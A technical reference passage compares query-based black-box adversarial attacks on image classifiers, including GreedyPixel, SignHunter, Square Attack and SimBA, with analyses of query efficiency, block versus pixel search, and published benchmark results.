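A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels. With two values per channel, 20,000 queries cover 5% of them, and with nine values about one in 1,900. To lower the loss as much overall with the same number of queries, each visit to a pixel would have to lower it about 3.4 times as much with three values as with two, and about 91 times as much with nine. These thresholds are somewhat lower if the attack visits the most important pixels first, because later visits then lower the loss less. In the parabola above, the best of nine levels lowers the loss by 0.090, one eighth more than the 0.080 from the better extreme. The loss would have to curve upward far more strongly than that to justify trying every colour.

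Most of the queries go to trying combinations of channel values. Trying m values per channel takes m³ queries if the three channels are varied jointly, but 3m if they are varied one at a time. Nine values per channel tried one channel at a time therefore take 27 queries, the same as three values per channel tried jointly. Varying one channel at a time works well when the effect of each channel doesn't depend on the values of the others.

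### Eight queries or three

If the loss is linear near the current image, an attacker does not need to try even the eight combinations of two values per channel. Raising each channel once on its own takes three queries and shows the sign of each slope, which determines the best combination. At three queries per pixel, 20,000 queries cover 6,666 pixels.

The five extra queries protect the attacker against interactions between channels. Write r, g and b for the directions in which the three channels move, each +1 or −1 (0 for no change), and suppose the loss is

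$$L = 0.10 + 0.01\,(r+g+b) + 0.03\,rg.$$

Raising any one channel alone takes the loss from 0.10 to 0.11, so an attacker who relies on these three probes lowers all three channels. The loss stays at 0.10 because the interaction term raises it when red and green are lowered together. The best of the eight combinations raises either red or green, lowers the other two channels, and reaches a loss of 0.06. A fourth query on the combined change would have shown the attacker that the prediction was wrong, but not which combination to use instead.

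An attack that already stands at a vertex has a safer option for three queries. It can flip one channel at a time and keep each flip that lowers the loss. In the example this finds 0.06 from the all-lowered combination, since raising red alone is an improvement. It can still get stuck. With the loss

$$L = 0.10 + 0.01\,(r+g) - 0.03\,rg,$$

an attack with both channels raised has a loss of 0.09. Flipping either one gives 0.13, so it rejects both flips, although flipping the two together gives 0.05. Joint enumeration finds that combination.

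With eight queries, the attack finds the best of the eight candidates because it measures their losses instead of predicting them. Whether this is worth giving up more than half of the pixels depends on how strongly the channels of real images interact. Wang and colleagues, whose attack uses the eight-query version, vary the budget, the image size and the order of the pixels in their experiments, but not the candidate set. They note that an attacker can submit the eight images at the same time, which saves time but not queries.

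### Zero as a candidate

If the loss is linear, a perturbation of zero is the best choice only at pixels where the slope is zero, and any other value does equally well there. In the AutoAttack counts, zero appears about as often as it would if the values were evenly spread. An attacker may still want zero as an option, to keep the loss from rising or to leave more of the image unchanged.

An attack can let a pixel keep its old value when no candidate improves on it. This takes no extra queries, because the attacker already has the loss of the current image. Adding zero to each channel's candidate set takes more queries, because it introduces 18 mixed combinations, in which some channels change and others don't. The first visit to a pixel then takes 26 queries instead of 8 (the 27th combination is the unaltered pixel, whose loss is already known). Some of these queries are redundant near the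 ends of the image range. At a white pixel, for example, clipping cancels +epsilon in every channel, so only 8 of the 27 combinations are distinct.

### GreedyPixel, step by step

GreedyPixel is the pixel-by-pixel method of Wang and colleagues. It uses the two-value set in all three channels and proceeds as follows.

1. The attack starts from the unaltered image, with a list that ranks the pixels. A surrogate model supplies the ranking, which costs no queries to the target.
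2. At the next pixel on the list, the attack forms the eight combinations of plus and minus epsilon and leaves all other pixels as they are.
3. It submits the eight images and computes the margin loss of each.
4. It keeps the combination with the lowest loss, provided that this is lower than the current loss. Otherwise the pixel keeps its old value.
5. It stops if the loss has fallen below zero or if the budget has no room for eight more queries. If not, it goes on to the next pixel and, after the last, starts again from the top of the list, where it may overwrite its earlier choices.

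The reject rule in the fourth step matters the first time the algorithm visits a pixel, because the pixel is still unchanged and "no change" isn't one of the eight candidate values. An earlier version of the algorithm always took the best of the eight, which could raise the loss. Wang and colleagues' claim that the loss never rises depends on this rule.

They tested the attack on 1,000 images from each dataset, with an epsilon of 4/255 and at most 20,000 queries per image. Among the comparison attacks in the table, MCG trains a network to generate perturbations, and GFCS combines a surrogate model's gradients with queries.

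| Target | Images | GreedyPixel: success | GreedyPixel: mean queries | Comparison attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 1,997 | MCG, 99.5% |
| VGG19-BN | ImageNet | 84.7% | 6,662 | GFCS, 71.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 60.0% | 13,152 | GFCS, 42.2% |
| ViT-Base | ImageNet | 37.8% | 16,096 | GFCS, 24.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the average attack ended after about 250 of the 1,024 pixels. The ImageNet averages appear to count each failure as 20,000 queries, which best fits GreedyPixel's results at other budgets. If so, its successes on ResNet-50 took about 8,600 queries each, enough for about 1,070 pixels, or 2% of the image, and its successes on VGG19-BN took about 4,300. GreedyPixel succeeds on more images than GFCS but seems to need more queries per success, since GFCS's successes on VGG19-BN took only about 700 if its average counts failures the same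 way.

The best evidence for trying only the extreme values comes from three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. Wang and colleagues let the attack, which uses no gradients, make all 20,000 queries, enough for more than two passes over the image. It succeeded on 16.4%, 14.0% and 21.3% of images. AutoAttack, which could use the true gradients and any value within the limit, succeeded on 16.7%, 14.2% and 21.8%, at most half a percentage point more.

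### How close to optimal is it?

Besides claiming good success rates, Wang and colleagues describe GreedyPixel's solution as optimal coordinate by coordinate and near-optimal overall, and call the method the strongest black-box attack to date.

When the attack updates a pixel, it chooses the candidate value that is best only given the other pixels at that moment. That value may no longer be the best after the next update changes another pixel. To establish that no pixel has a better candidate value, the attack must complete a full pass without changing anything. One pass over a 224-by-224 image takes 401,408 queries, about twenty times the budget in the main experiment, where the attack never tried 95% of the pixels. On CIFAR-10 a full pass fits within the query budget, but most attacks succeed and stop long before completing one.

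Such a pass also would not prove that the solution is close to the best overall. In the second interaction example above, if the two coordinates belong to different pixels, GreedyPixel tests them separately, rejects each flip, and stays at 0.09 when 0.05 is available. It rejects the first flip because it accepts only immediate gains. Wang and colleagues argue that following immediate gains instead of the gradient lets a greedy search avoid the local minima that trap gradient descent. Their evidence is a set of loss curves on which GreedyPixel ends lower than PGD. The curves don't show how close GreedyPixel came to the lowest possible loss, which is unknown for these images.

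Moon and colleagues are more careful about a closely related search. Greedy methods have strong guarantees when the loss is submodular, meaning that each change gains less the more changes came before it. Moon and colleagues show that adversarial losses need not be submodular. For example, suppose an attacker wants to raise the loss log(1 + e^(x₁+x₂)), where both coordinates start at −1. Moving the first to +1 gains 0.57, and then moving the second to +1 gains more, 1.43.

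They prove a limited bound for their own search, which flips signs back and forth until no single flip helps. Either the solution it finds or its exact opposite reaches at least a third of the best value, less a penalty for the departure from diminishing returns. The penalty can grow with the number of pairs of coordinates, and once it exceeds the best value, the bound guarantees nothing. The proof also requires a loss that is never negative. An attacker can meet this condition by adding a constant to the loss, but a large constant makes the guarantee weak. An attack also only has to change the label, and a perturbation's closeness to the optimum doesn't determine whether it does so.

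Wang and colleagues' results don't establish that GreedyPixel is the strongest attack, because their tables leave out Square Attack, which they discuss only in the text. The black-box attacks they tested under the same epsilon limit all rely on surrogates, trained generators or both. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) allows an indirect comparison, since it reports results for Square Attack at the same epsilon. Both papers use a standard ResNet-50 from RobustBench, a public collection of models. After 1,000 iterations of Square Attack, the model misclassified 84.6% of Oe and colleagues' images, including those it had wrong from the start. Even if those made up a quarter of the total, Square Attack changed the label on about 80% of the rest, compared with 60% for GreedyPixel with a budget of 20,000. The two papers used different images, so the gap is approximate, but it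 is large and favors Square Attack.

### SignHunter: flipping many coordinates at once

In Oe and colleagues' test, SignHunter made the same ResNet-50 misclassify 80.8% of images. SignHunter uses the same two values per coordinate as GreedyPixel but, unlike GreedyPixel, can change thousands of coordinates in one query.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly designed SignHunter around the vertex argument. If the best perturbation depends only on the signs of the slopes, an attacker doesn't need to estimate their sizes. An attack can also succeed with some of the signs wrong. In a preliminary experiment, they gave FGSM the correct signs for the steepest 30% of coordinates and random signs for the rest. The attack still fooled standard MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers on about 70% of images.

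The attack starts from an arbitrary list of signs, for example all plus. It flips the whole list and keeps the flip unless the loss gets worse. It then does the same with the first half of the list, the second half, each quarter, each eighth, and so on down to single coordinates. For a linear loss, flipping a group G changes the loss by

$$-2\sum_{i\in G} g_i\,\delta_i,$$

so each test is a vote among the coordinates in the group, with steeper slopes counting for more.

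Suppose there are eight coordinates with equally steep slopes and the best signs are + + + + − − − −. SignHunter starts with all plus signs, so four are right. Flipping all eight also gets four right, and SignHunter accepts the tie. Flipping the first half back makes all eight right, after three queries including the one on the starting point. An attack that flipped coordinates one at a time would need nine. With 150,528 coordinates in the same pattern, SignHunter would still need three queries and the other attack would need 150,529. If the eight best signs instead alternate, as in + − + − + − + −, flipping any of SignHunter's groups of two or more ends in a tie, so it makes no progress until it reaches single coordinates. It then needs 16 queries in total, while the one-at-a-time attack still needs nine.

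Real images lie between these cases, but flipping large groups helps even when the signs follow no pattern. Suppose all 150,528 slopes are equally steep and have random signs. In a group of k coordinates, the numbers of right and wrong signs typically differ by about 0.8√k, and one flip of the whole group can put the right signs in the majority. After 1,023 flips, SignHunter has settled 512 groups of 294 coordinates each, with a total surplus of about 7,000 right signs. Flipping one coordinate at a time would settle only 1,023 coordinates in as many flips. But on this assumption SignHunter does no better than NES, which gains about the same 7,000 from 512 random directions at two queries each. Any advantage over NES has to come from neighbouring coordinates that need the same sign.

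### Query bounds and results

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also ask how few queries could reveal all the signs. They imagine a classifier that returns the number of wrong signs in each guess. With n coordinates, there are n + 1 possible counts, so each query provides at most log₂(n + 1) bits, and identifying the correct list of signs among 2ⁿ possibilities takes at least n / log₂(n + 1) queries. They credit this bound to Vaishampayan (2012). For a linear loss, SignHunter's full schedule recovers every sign within 2^(⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1) queries and then matches FGSM. The table compares these figures with the number of queries the attack needed in practice under l-infinity limits of 0.3 (MNIST), 12/255 (CIFAR-10) and 0.05 (ImageNet), with a budget of 10,000 queries.

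| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinates | 784 | 3,072 | 268,203 |
| Lower bound, if the answer is the number of wrong signs | 82 | 266 | 14,873 |
| Flipping one coordinate at a time | 785 | 3,073 | 268,204 |
| SignHunter, upper bound for all signs | 2,048 | 8,192 | 1,048,576 |
| SignHunter, mean queries per success | 11 | 121 | 579 |
| SignHunter, failure rate | 0% | 7% | 2% |

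SignHunter's guaranteed maximum number of queries for recovering every sign is two to four times that of the simplest method. In practice, it uses fewer queries than even the lower bound for recovering them all, because the attack succeeds while most of the signs are still unknown.

The lower bound also has little to do with real classifiers. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly write that their approach guarantees this number of queries, but a lower bound only means that no method can guarantee fewer. You also can't tell from a margin loss how many signs are wrong, because steep and shallow coordinates contribute to it unequally. They tried to estimate the number of wrong signs from the loss on an artificial problem with 80 coordinates. When all the slopes were equally steep, an existing search method found every sign in about 22 queries. With two different steepnesses, it used 51 queries and still got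 four signs wrong.

These results were the best of their kind in 2019. Under the same l-infinity limits, NES failed on 63% of MNIST images, 37% of CIFAR-10 images and 26% of ImageNet images. Bandits, a later method from Ilyas and colleagues that reuses information from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels, failed on 68%, 95% and 7% respectively. Some of these figures look too high, because Yan and colleagues' NES attacks on CIFAR-10 failed on at most 5.1% of images with the same budget and a smaller epsilon, though against other models. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly had tuned the rival attacks on an artificial loss function, which may explain the difference.

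SignHunter's results on two public challenges depend less on how well competing attacks were tuned. In each challenge, participants attacked an adversarially trained model whose parameters were initially secret. With up to 5,000 queries per image, SignHunter reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 47.16%, compared with 44.71% for the best white-box attack on record. On MNIST, the corresponding accuracies were 91.47% and 88.56%. The earlier black-box entries did worse, but they were transfer attacks that sent no exploratory queries.

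The MNIST challenge also provided a small, accidental test of zero as a candidate value. Once SignHunter has gone through all the coordinates, it starts again from the perturbed image with steps of epsilon. A coordinate at +epsilon that takes a step down then lands on zero instead of −epsilon. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly noticed that the attack became less effective at the start of each new round and suspected this was because it had left the vertices. They proposed doubling the step size to fix this but left that for later work.

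Newer attacks have overtaken SignHunter. Oe and colleagues compared it with Square Attack and Moon and colleagues' attack on 19 ImageNet models, most of them adversarially trained, at an epsilon of 4/255. SignHunter was ahead of both on every model after 100 iterations, but had fallen behind Square Attack by 1,000. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, for example, the share of misclassified images rose from 52.6% to 54.9% under SignHunter and from 51.5% to 58.7% under Square Attack. Oe and colleagues' own attack, which flips irregular patches of similar colour, reached 62.0%. All four attacks choose between plus and minus epsilon, so the candidate values can't explain the differences in their results. The attacks do differ in which coordinates they change together.

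## When do blocks and smooth patterns beat single pixels?

An attacker can use a query to change a single coordinate or a group of coordinates together. Changing a group usually affects the loss more, but an image contains fewer groups than coordinates, so the attacker runs out of them sooner. The calculation below, which is original to this reference, shows how these two effects balance when the loss is linear.

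### Blocks of 64 against single coordinates

Take a 224-by-224 colour image whose 150,528 slopes are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker makes one query per unit, where a unit is either one coordinate or a block of 64 coordinates (8 by 8 pixels in one colour channel). The query raises the whole unit by epsilon. If the loss goes up, the attacker lowers the unit by epsilon instead, and on a linear loss this needs no second query to check. Either way, the loss falls by epsilon times the absolute value of the summed slopes, which for b coordinates averages

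$$\mathbb{E}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i\right| = \sqrt{\frac{2b}{\pi}} \approx 0.8\sqrt{b}.$$

A single coordinate therefore lowers the loss by about 0.8 epsilon per query, and a block by about 6.4 epsilon. But there are only 2,352 blocks. Once the attacker has used them all, the loss is about 15,000 epsilon lower, and blocks of this size can't lower it any further. Single coordinates reach the same reduction after 18,816 queries (d divided by √b). After 150,528 queries, one for each coordinate, they have lowered the loss by about 120,000 epsilon, eight times as much as the blocks.

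A budget of 10,000 queries runs out well before that crossover. By then, searching single coordinates has lowered the loss by about 8,000 epsilon, little more than half of what the blocks achieved in under a quarter of the queries. The attacker can also split the blocks into quarters instead of stopping. Each split takes only three queries, because the fourth quarter's sum is the block's known total minus the other three sums.

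| Smallest unit so far | Queries so far | Reduction, splitting blocks | Reduction, single coordinates only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8×8 | 2,352 | 15,000 ε | 1,900 ε |
| 4×4 | 9,408 | 30,000 ε | 7,500 ε |
| 2×2 | 37,632 | 60,000 ε | 30,000 ε |
| 1×1 | 150,528 | 120,000 ε | 120,000 ε |

An attacker who splits is ahead all the way and reaches the same perturbation at the end.

Since the slopes in this model are independent, 64 coordinates scattered over the image would do as well as a compact block. The whole advantage comes from moving more coordinates per query. Compact blocks have an advantage of their own only if neighbouring slopes tend to agree. Suppose any two slopes in the same block have correlation r. The variance of their sum is then b(1 + (b−1)r), and single coordinates draw level after

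$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(b-1)\,r}{b}}$$

queries.

| Correlation within a block | Reduction per block query | Queries until single coordinates draw level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.4 ε | 18,816 |
| 0.1 | 17.2 ε | 50,800 |
| 0.25 | 26.1 ε | 77,000 |
| 0.5 | 36.4 ε | 107,300 |
| 1 | 51.1 ε | 150,528 (the last query) |

Even a weak correlation pushes the crossover far beyond the usual query budgets, and with perfect correlation single coordinates never overtake blocks. The square root in the formula is ρ from the earlier cosine formula, the share of the gradient's length that lies inside the search space. Correlation can also be negative. If the slopes alternate in sign like the squares of a chessboard, the slopes in every 8-by-8 block sum to zero, so the blocks are useless.

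### Do neighbouring slopes agree?

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) divided the gradient for each of 5,000 ImageNet images into square tiles, replaced the entries in each tile with their average, and computed the cosine between the result and the original gradient. This cosine is ρ for a search space made of tiles. It stayed relatively high even when the tiles were large.

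"Prior Convictions" proves that NES is close to the best possible estimator for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. Any large reduction in queries therefore has to come from prior knowledge about the gradient, and the paper's attack, Bandits, uses two kinds. The first is that the gradient changes little between steps (the cosine between successive gradients was about 0.9), so the attack keeps a running estimate and corrects it with two queries per round. The second is the tile prior, under which the running estimate holds one value per tile and channel. The attack copies that value to every pixel of the tile before it submits an image.

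Ilyas and colleagues tested the running estimate and the tile prior on Inception-v3 with an epsilon of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. NES failed on 22.2% of images, the running estimate alone on 11.6%, and the running estimate with the tile prior on 4.6%. Successful attacks took an average of 1,735, 1,781 and 1,117 queries, respectively. The running estimate averaged slightly more queries than NES because it also succeeded on harder images. On the images where NES succeeded, the averages were 1,735, 1,214 and 703, so adding the tile prior to the running estimate cut queries by about 40%.

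### Large blocks first, then smaller ones

The attack in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* splits its blocks much as the linear model suggests, but it doesn't estimate a gradient. Moon and colleagues set every coordinate to plus or minus epsilon, so the set S of coordinates at plus epsilon describes the whole perturbation. The attacker looks for the set with the largest value of

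$$F(S) = f\Big(x + \epsilon\sum_{i\in S} e_i - \epsilon\sum_{i\notin S} e_i\Big),$$

where f is a loss that grows as the classifier becomes less confident in the true class. In practice the elements of S are blocks, and the search runs as follows.

1. All blocks start at minus epsilon. The attack takes a batch of 64 and measures how much the loss would rise if it moved each block to plus epsilon.
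2. It ranks the blocks by these gains and measures the top one again. If the new gain is positive and still at least as large as the next gain on the list, the block moves to plus epsilon. If the gain has dropped below the next one, the block goes back into the list with its new value.
3. When the top block no longer has a positive gain, the attack runs the same procedure in reverse, moving blocks back to minus epsilon where this raises the loss.
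4. After all the batches, it splits each block into four, which inherit its sign, and starts again.

Measuring only the top block again is called lazy greedy search. Ordinary greedy search measures every remaining block after each move, so moving 32 of 64 blocks takes 1,552 queries. The lazy version can do it in as few as 96.

The shortcut is guaranteed to find the best block only if the loss is submodular, meaning that a block's gain never grows as other blocks move. In the earlier counterexample, the second coordinate's gain rises once the first has moved, but a lazy search would still use the old value and might move a worse coordinate first. If a stored gain is negative, the search may stop even though the actual gain has become positive. Moon and colleagues accept this risk, arguing that such algorithms still work reasonably well when submodularity fails only mildly.

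For ImageNet, the attack searches a 256-by-256 grid, which is then stretched to Inception-v3's 299-by-299 input. The first blocks are 32 cells wide, which gives 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 blocks. Each halving of the width quadruples the count, to 768, then 3,072, and so on. The table gives results for 10,000 images, with at most 10,000 queries per image. The second-to-last column shows the average number of queries on images where NES also succeeded, and the last column shows the success rate at a much smaller epsilon.

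| Attack | Success, ε = 0.05 | Mean queries | Median queries | Mean where NES succeeded | Success, ε = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NES | 80.3% | 1,660 | 900 | 1,660 | 48.2% |
| Bandits | 94.9% | 1,030 | 286 | 603 | 72.4% |
| Moon and colleagues | 98.5% | 722 | 237 | 376 | 81.3% |

If about half the blocks end up at plus epsilon, one pass over the first 192 blocks takes roughly 390 queries. The median was 237 queries, so most successes would then have come before the attack split any block. In targeted attacks with a limit of 100,000 queries, it averaged 7,485 queries, compared with 16,284 for NES and 26,421 for Bandits. Bandits uses a tile prior, so sharing values within tiles doesn't guarantee an efficient attack.

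### Square Attack, step by step

Both of those attacks keep their blocks on a fixed grid. Square Attack can put a square anywhere, and the l-infinity version works like this:

1. The attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each stripe has plus or minus epsilon, chosen at random, in each colour channel.
2. It looks up the current side length in a fixed schedule and places a square of that size at a random position.
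3. It chooses a random sign for each channel and sets all the square's coordinates in that channel to plus or minus epsilon.
4. It submits the image. If the margin loss has fallen, the square stays, and otherwise the attack restores what was there before.
5. It repeats the last three steps until the label changes or the budget runs out.

Two signs in each of three channels give the eight possible colours that GreedyPixel tries one by one at every pixel. Square Attack tries one random colour on up to 2,500 pixels at once and then moves on. Later squares can overlap earlier ones, so they can correct earlier mistakes.

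The first squares cover 5% of the image, and Andriushchenko and colleagues halve this share eight times over a budget of 10,000. On a 224-by-224 image, the side lengths come to:

| Iterations, up to | 10 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side of the square, in pixels | 50 | 35 | 25 | 18 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

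The exact size of the first squares matters little. On a ResNet-50, the average stayed below 140 queries for starting sizes from 1.25% to 40% of the image.

Andriushchenko and colleagues justify using squares by the way convolutional networks slide small filters across the image. A filter can respond most strongly when all the pixels under it have changed, so they look for the shape of a given area that contains the most complete filter positions. For 36 changed pixels and a 3-by-3 filter, a 6-by-6 square contains 16 positions, a 4-by-9 rectangle 14, and a 2-by-18 strip none. They prove that shapes as close as possible to a square always contain the most. But the proof covers only the largest response a filter could have. A filter whose weights add up to zero, such as a simple edge detector, doesn't respond at all to the inside of a square of one colour.

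### What the ablation shows

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran an ablation, changing one part of their method at a time to see what each contributed. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and a normally trained ResNet-50, with an epsilon of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Every version succeeded on all the images, so the query counts are comparable.

| Pixels changed | Signs | Starting perturbation | Mean queries | Median queries |
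| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scattered | Independent | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | Independent | Random | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One for all channels | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random | 91 | 26 |
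| Square | One per channel | Random squares | 90 | 20 |
| Square | One per channel | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Scattered pixels with independent signs need 401 queries on average, and squares with one sign per channel need 73. Switching to squares alone reduces the average by a factor of 2.6, while switching to a common sign alone reduces it by a factor of only 1.2. If each change had the same effect with or without the other, making both would reduce the average to about 129. The actual average is 73, so a common sign helps much more when the pixels are neighbours, as one would expect if the loss has similar slopes at neighbouring pixels. In the extreme case where all the slopes under a 50-by-50 square are equal, a common sign changes a linear loss about 63 times as much as independent signs do.

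The exact shape matters less than colour. Rectangles of the same average area need an average of 93 queries, although the irregular patches in Oe and colleagues' attack did better than squares in the comparison described earlier. If the change must have the same sign in all three colour channels, the square can only be uniformly lighter or darker, and the average rises to 129 queries.

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that their search converges for squares with independent signs, under assumptions about the smoothness of the loss. The proof doesn't cover squares with one sign per channel, because these can miss slopes that alternate in sign, as the blocks did on the chessboard. In practice, however, squares with one sign per channel need about half as many queries as squares with independent signs.

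Repeating the full attack with ten random seeds gave an average of 72 queries with a standard deviation of 2, so even the gap between horizontal and vertical stripes is probably not due to chance, and the gaps to other attacks are larger. The next table uses the same epsilon and budget.

| Attack | Inception-v3: failures | Mean queries | Median queries | ResNet-50: failures | Mean queries | Median queries |
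| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandits | 3.4% | 957 | 218 | 1.4% | 727 | 136 |
| Moon and colleagues | 1.5% | 722 | 237 | – | – | – |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 | 0.1% | 129 | 39 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |

On VGG-16-BN, another convolutional network, the median was one query, so the starting stripes alone fooled the classifier on at least half the images.

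Andriushchenko and colleagues also corrected a mistake in the published Bandits code, which selected test images without applying the input scaling used to train the classifiers. After the correction, Bandits failed on 2.0% of images against VGG-16-BN instead of the published 8.4%. Older comparisons with Bandits may therefore make it look weaker than it is.

### Smooth waves instead of pixels

Like blocks, low-frequency cosine patterns move many coordinates together, but their brightness rises and falls gradually across the whole image instead of changing at sharp edges. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) compare these patterns with single coordinates using SimBA, an attack so simple that little else differs between the two versions.

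SimBA draws directions from a fixed list of orthogonal unit vectors. It adds 0.2 times the direction to the image and keeps the change if the probability of the true class falls. Otherwise, it tries subtracting the same amount, and if that also fails, it permanently discards the direction. This takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries per direction on average. Ignoring clipping, the total change to the image has an l2 length of 0.2√T after T accepted steps, so an l2 limit of 5 allows 625 accepted steps.

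In the pixel version, a step changes one coordinate by 0.2, or 51 brightness levels. The low-frequency version, SimBA-DCT (named after the discrete cosine transform), takes steps of the same length but spreads each over one channel's 50,176 pixels, typically changing each pixel by less than a quarter of a level. Andriushchenko and colleagues list 28 frequencies in each direction as the setting for ResNet-50, which gives 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 patterns, the same as the number of 8-by-8 blocks in the linear model.

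On one ImageNet image and a ResNet-50, either adding or subtracting a step lowered the true class's probability for 98% of the low-frequency directions, compared with 73% of the pixel directions. The low-frequency steps also lowered it by more. The results over 1,000 images are less one-sided.

| | Single coordinates | Low-frequency patterns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untargeted, ImageNet: success | 98.6% | 97.8% |
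| Mean / median queries | 1,665 / 944 | 1,283 / 582 |
| Mean l2 length | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Targeted, ImageNet: success | 100% | 96.5% |
| Mean / median queries | 7,899 / 7,038 | 8,824 / 4,854 |
| Targeted, CIFAR-10: success | 100% | 100% |
| Mean / median queries | 322 / 297 | 353 / 312 |

Low-frequency patterns need fewer queries than single pixels on a typical ImageNet image and produce smaller perturbations. In the targeted attacks, their median query count is almost a third lower, but their mean is higher because a minority of images need very many queries. Some attacks still fail after 60,000 queries. Guo and colleagues suggest choosing the frequency range separately for each image but leave that for later work.

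On CIFAR-10 the advantage disappears, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the smaller images. The linear model is consistent with this explanation. With 3,072 independent slopes, single coordinates catch up with 8-by-8 blocks after 384 queries, instead of 18,816 for the larger images, and a typical SimBA attack on CIFAR-10 takes about 300 queries.

SimBA uses each direction once and can't revise it, so its success rate stops rising when the perturbation reaches the l2 limit. Attacks that use squares or splittable blocks avoid this weakness. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that under an l2 limit of 5, SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of images against Inception-v3, while the l2 version of Square Attack failed on 7.1%.

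### Does a coarser search space hold an attack back?

An attack that sets each pixel separately can produce every perturbation that Square Attack can, and many more, so its best possible perturbation is at least as good. But an attacker with a few thousand queries doesn't come near the best perturbation in either space, so the coarser search isn't necessarily worse.

Square Attack's coarser search beat GreedyPixel in the earlier comparison at an epsilon of 4/255, and the gap is wider using Square Attack's result from a test by Andriushchenko and colleagues at the same epsilon. In their test, Square Attack succeeded on 99.7% of images against a ResNet-50, with a median of 213 queries and a limit of 10,000. GreedyPixel's success rate was 60.0% with a limit of 20,000. The images differed and the networks may have too, but neither difference is likely to explain a gap of 40 percentage points.

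An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues helps explain why the smaller space is enough. They ran FGSM with mostly random signs, supplying the correct signs for a random 20% of coordinates, whereas Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly had supplied them for the steepest 30%. With an epsilon of 0.05, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 60% of ImageNet images. If the loss is linear, such a perturbation achieves a fifth of the largest possible reduction in loss. A perturbation made of blocks can achieve a fraction ρ of that maximum. For 8-by-8 blocks, ρ exceeds a fifth once neighbouring slopes have a correlation of 0.03.

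Some restrictions make an attack worse. Limiting the squares to two colours raised the average number of queries from 73 to 129, and limiting SimBA to low frequencies made it fail on some of the hardest images. A restriction helps when the loss hardly changes in most of the directions it removes. If it removes useful directions, as these two did, the attack needs more queries or fails on images that a wider search would have solved.

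### Do squares still work on transformers?

To test whether squares work only because they fit convolutional filters, Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked networks built differently, starting with three that use dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels. Square Attack succeeded on every image, with averages between 48 and 86 queries, about the same as on the ordinary ResNet-50.

Vision transformers are a harder test. ViT-B/16, a common one, cuts the image into 16-by-16-pixel patches and relates them to one another without sliding small filters over them. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) attacked it and four convolutional networks with an epsilon of 8/255, using 100 ImageNet images per network. They allowed 10,000 iterations for SimBA and Square Attack and 5,000 for Bandits. SimBA used cosine patterns in 8-by-8 blocks.

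| Classifier | SimBA | Square Attack | Bandits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 77% | 100% | 47% |
| ResNet-18 | 85% | 100% | 37% |
| VGG-16 | 84% | 100% | 49% |
| ResNet-50 | 43% | 81% | 25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46% | 100% | 28% |

The transformer was slightly easier to attack than the ResNet-50 with all three methods, so these results show no sign that squares depend on convolution. The absolute figures need some care because Tariolle and Yger deliberately replaced Square Attack's margin loss with one that only pushes the true class down. In a separate test on ResNet-50 with 15,000 iterations, this version succeeded on 85.0% of images and the margin-loss version on 98.7%. The Bandits results are also surprisingly low. Moon and colleagues measured a 91.3% success rate for Bandits at nearly the same epsilon, though on Inception-v3 and with 10,000 queries. The Bandits settings may therefore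 have been poorly suited to these networks.

A high success rate also doesn't prove that squares are the reason for it. Proving this would take an ablation on a transformer that compares squares with scattered pixels, and neither Tariolle and Yger nor Andriushchenko and colleagues report one. The explanation based on neighbouring slopes is at least consistent with the result, because it requires only that the slopes agree, whatever the network.

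The starting stripes seem to carry over less well to ViT-B/16 than the rest of Square Attack. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026), Square Attack at an epsilon of 0.05 succeeded on 99.6% of images on Inception-v3, with an average of 221 queries and a median of 31. On ViT-B/16, it succeeded on 99.9%, with an average of 204 and a median of 102. The paper attributes the higher median to the initialisation. The ResNet-50 ablation supports this, since replacing the stripes with a random start raised the median from 11 to 26 but the average by only a quarter.

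## What changes when only a few pixels or one region may be altered?

A sparse attack may alter only a few pixels, or only one region, but it can give them any colour. The number of changed pixels is limited, instead of the size of each change (epsilon). Under an l-infinity limit, changing one pixel doesn't restrict changes to the others, so the attacker never has to choose between positions. In a sparse attack, changing a pixel in a poor position leaves one fewer to change elsewhere, so the attacker has to search for positions as well as colours.

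### Counting the choices

An attacker who may change k of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, with m colours to choose from at each, has this many perturbations:

$$\binom{1024}{k}\,m^k.$$

Setting each of a pixel's three channels to 0 or 1 gives eight extreme colours, while an ordinary image file allows 256³, or about 16.8 million, colours per pixel. The last row of the table gives the count for 50 pixels of a 224-by-224 image.

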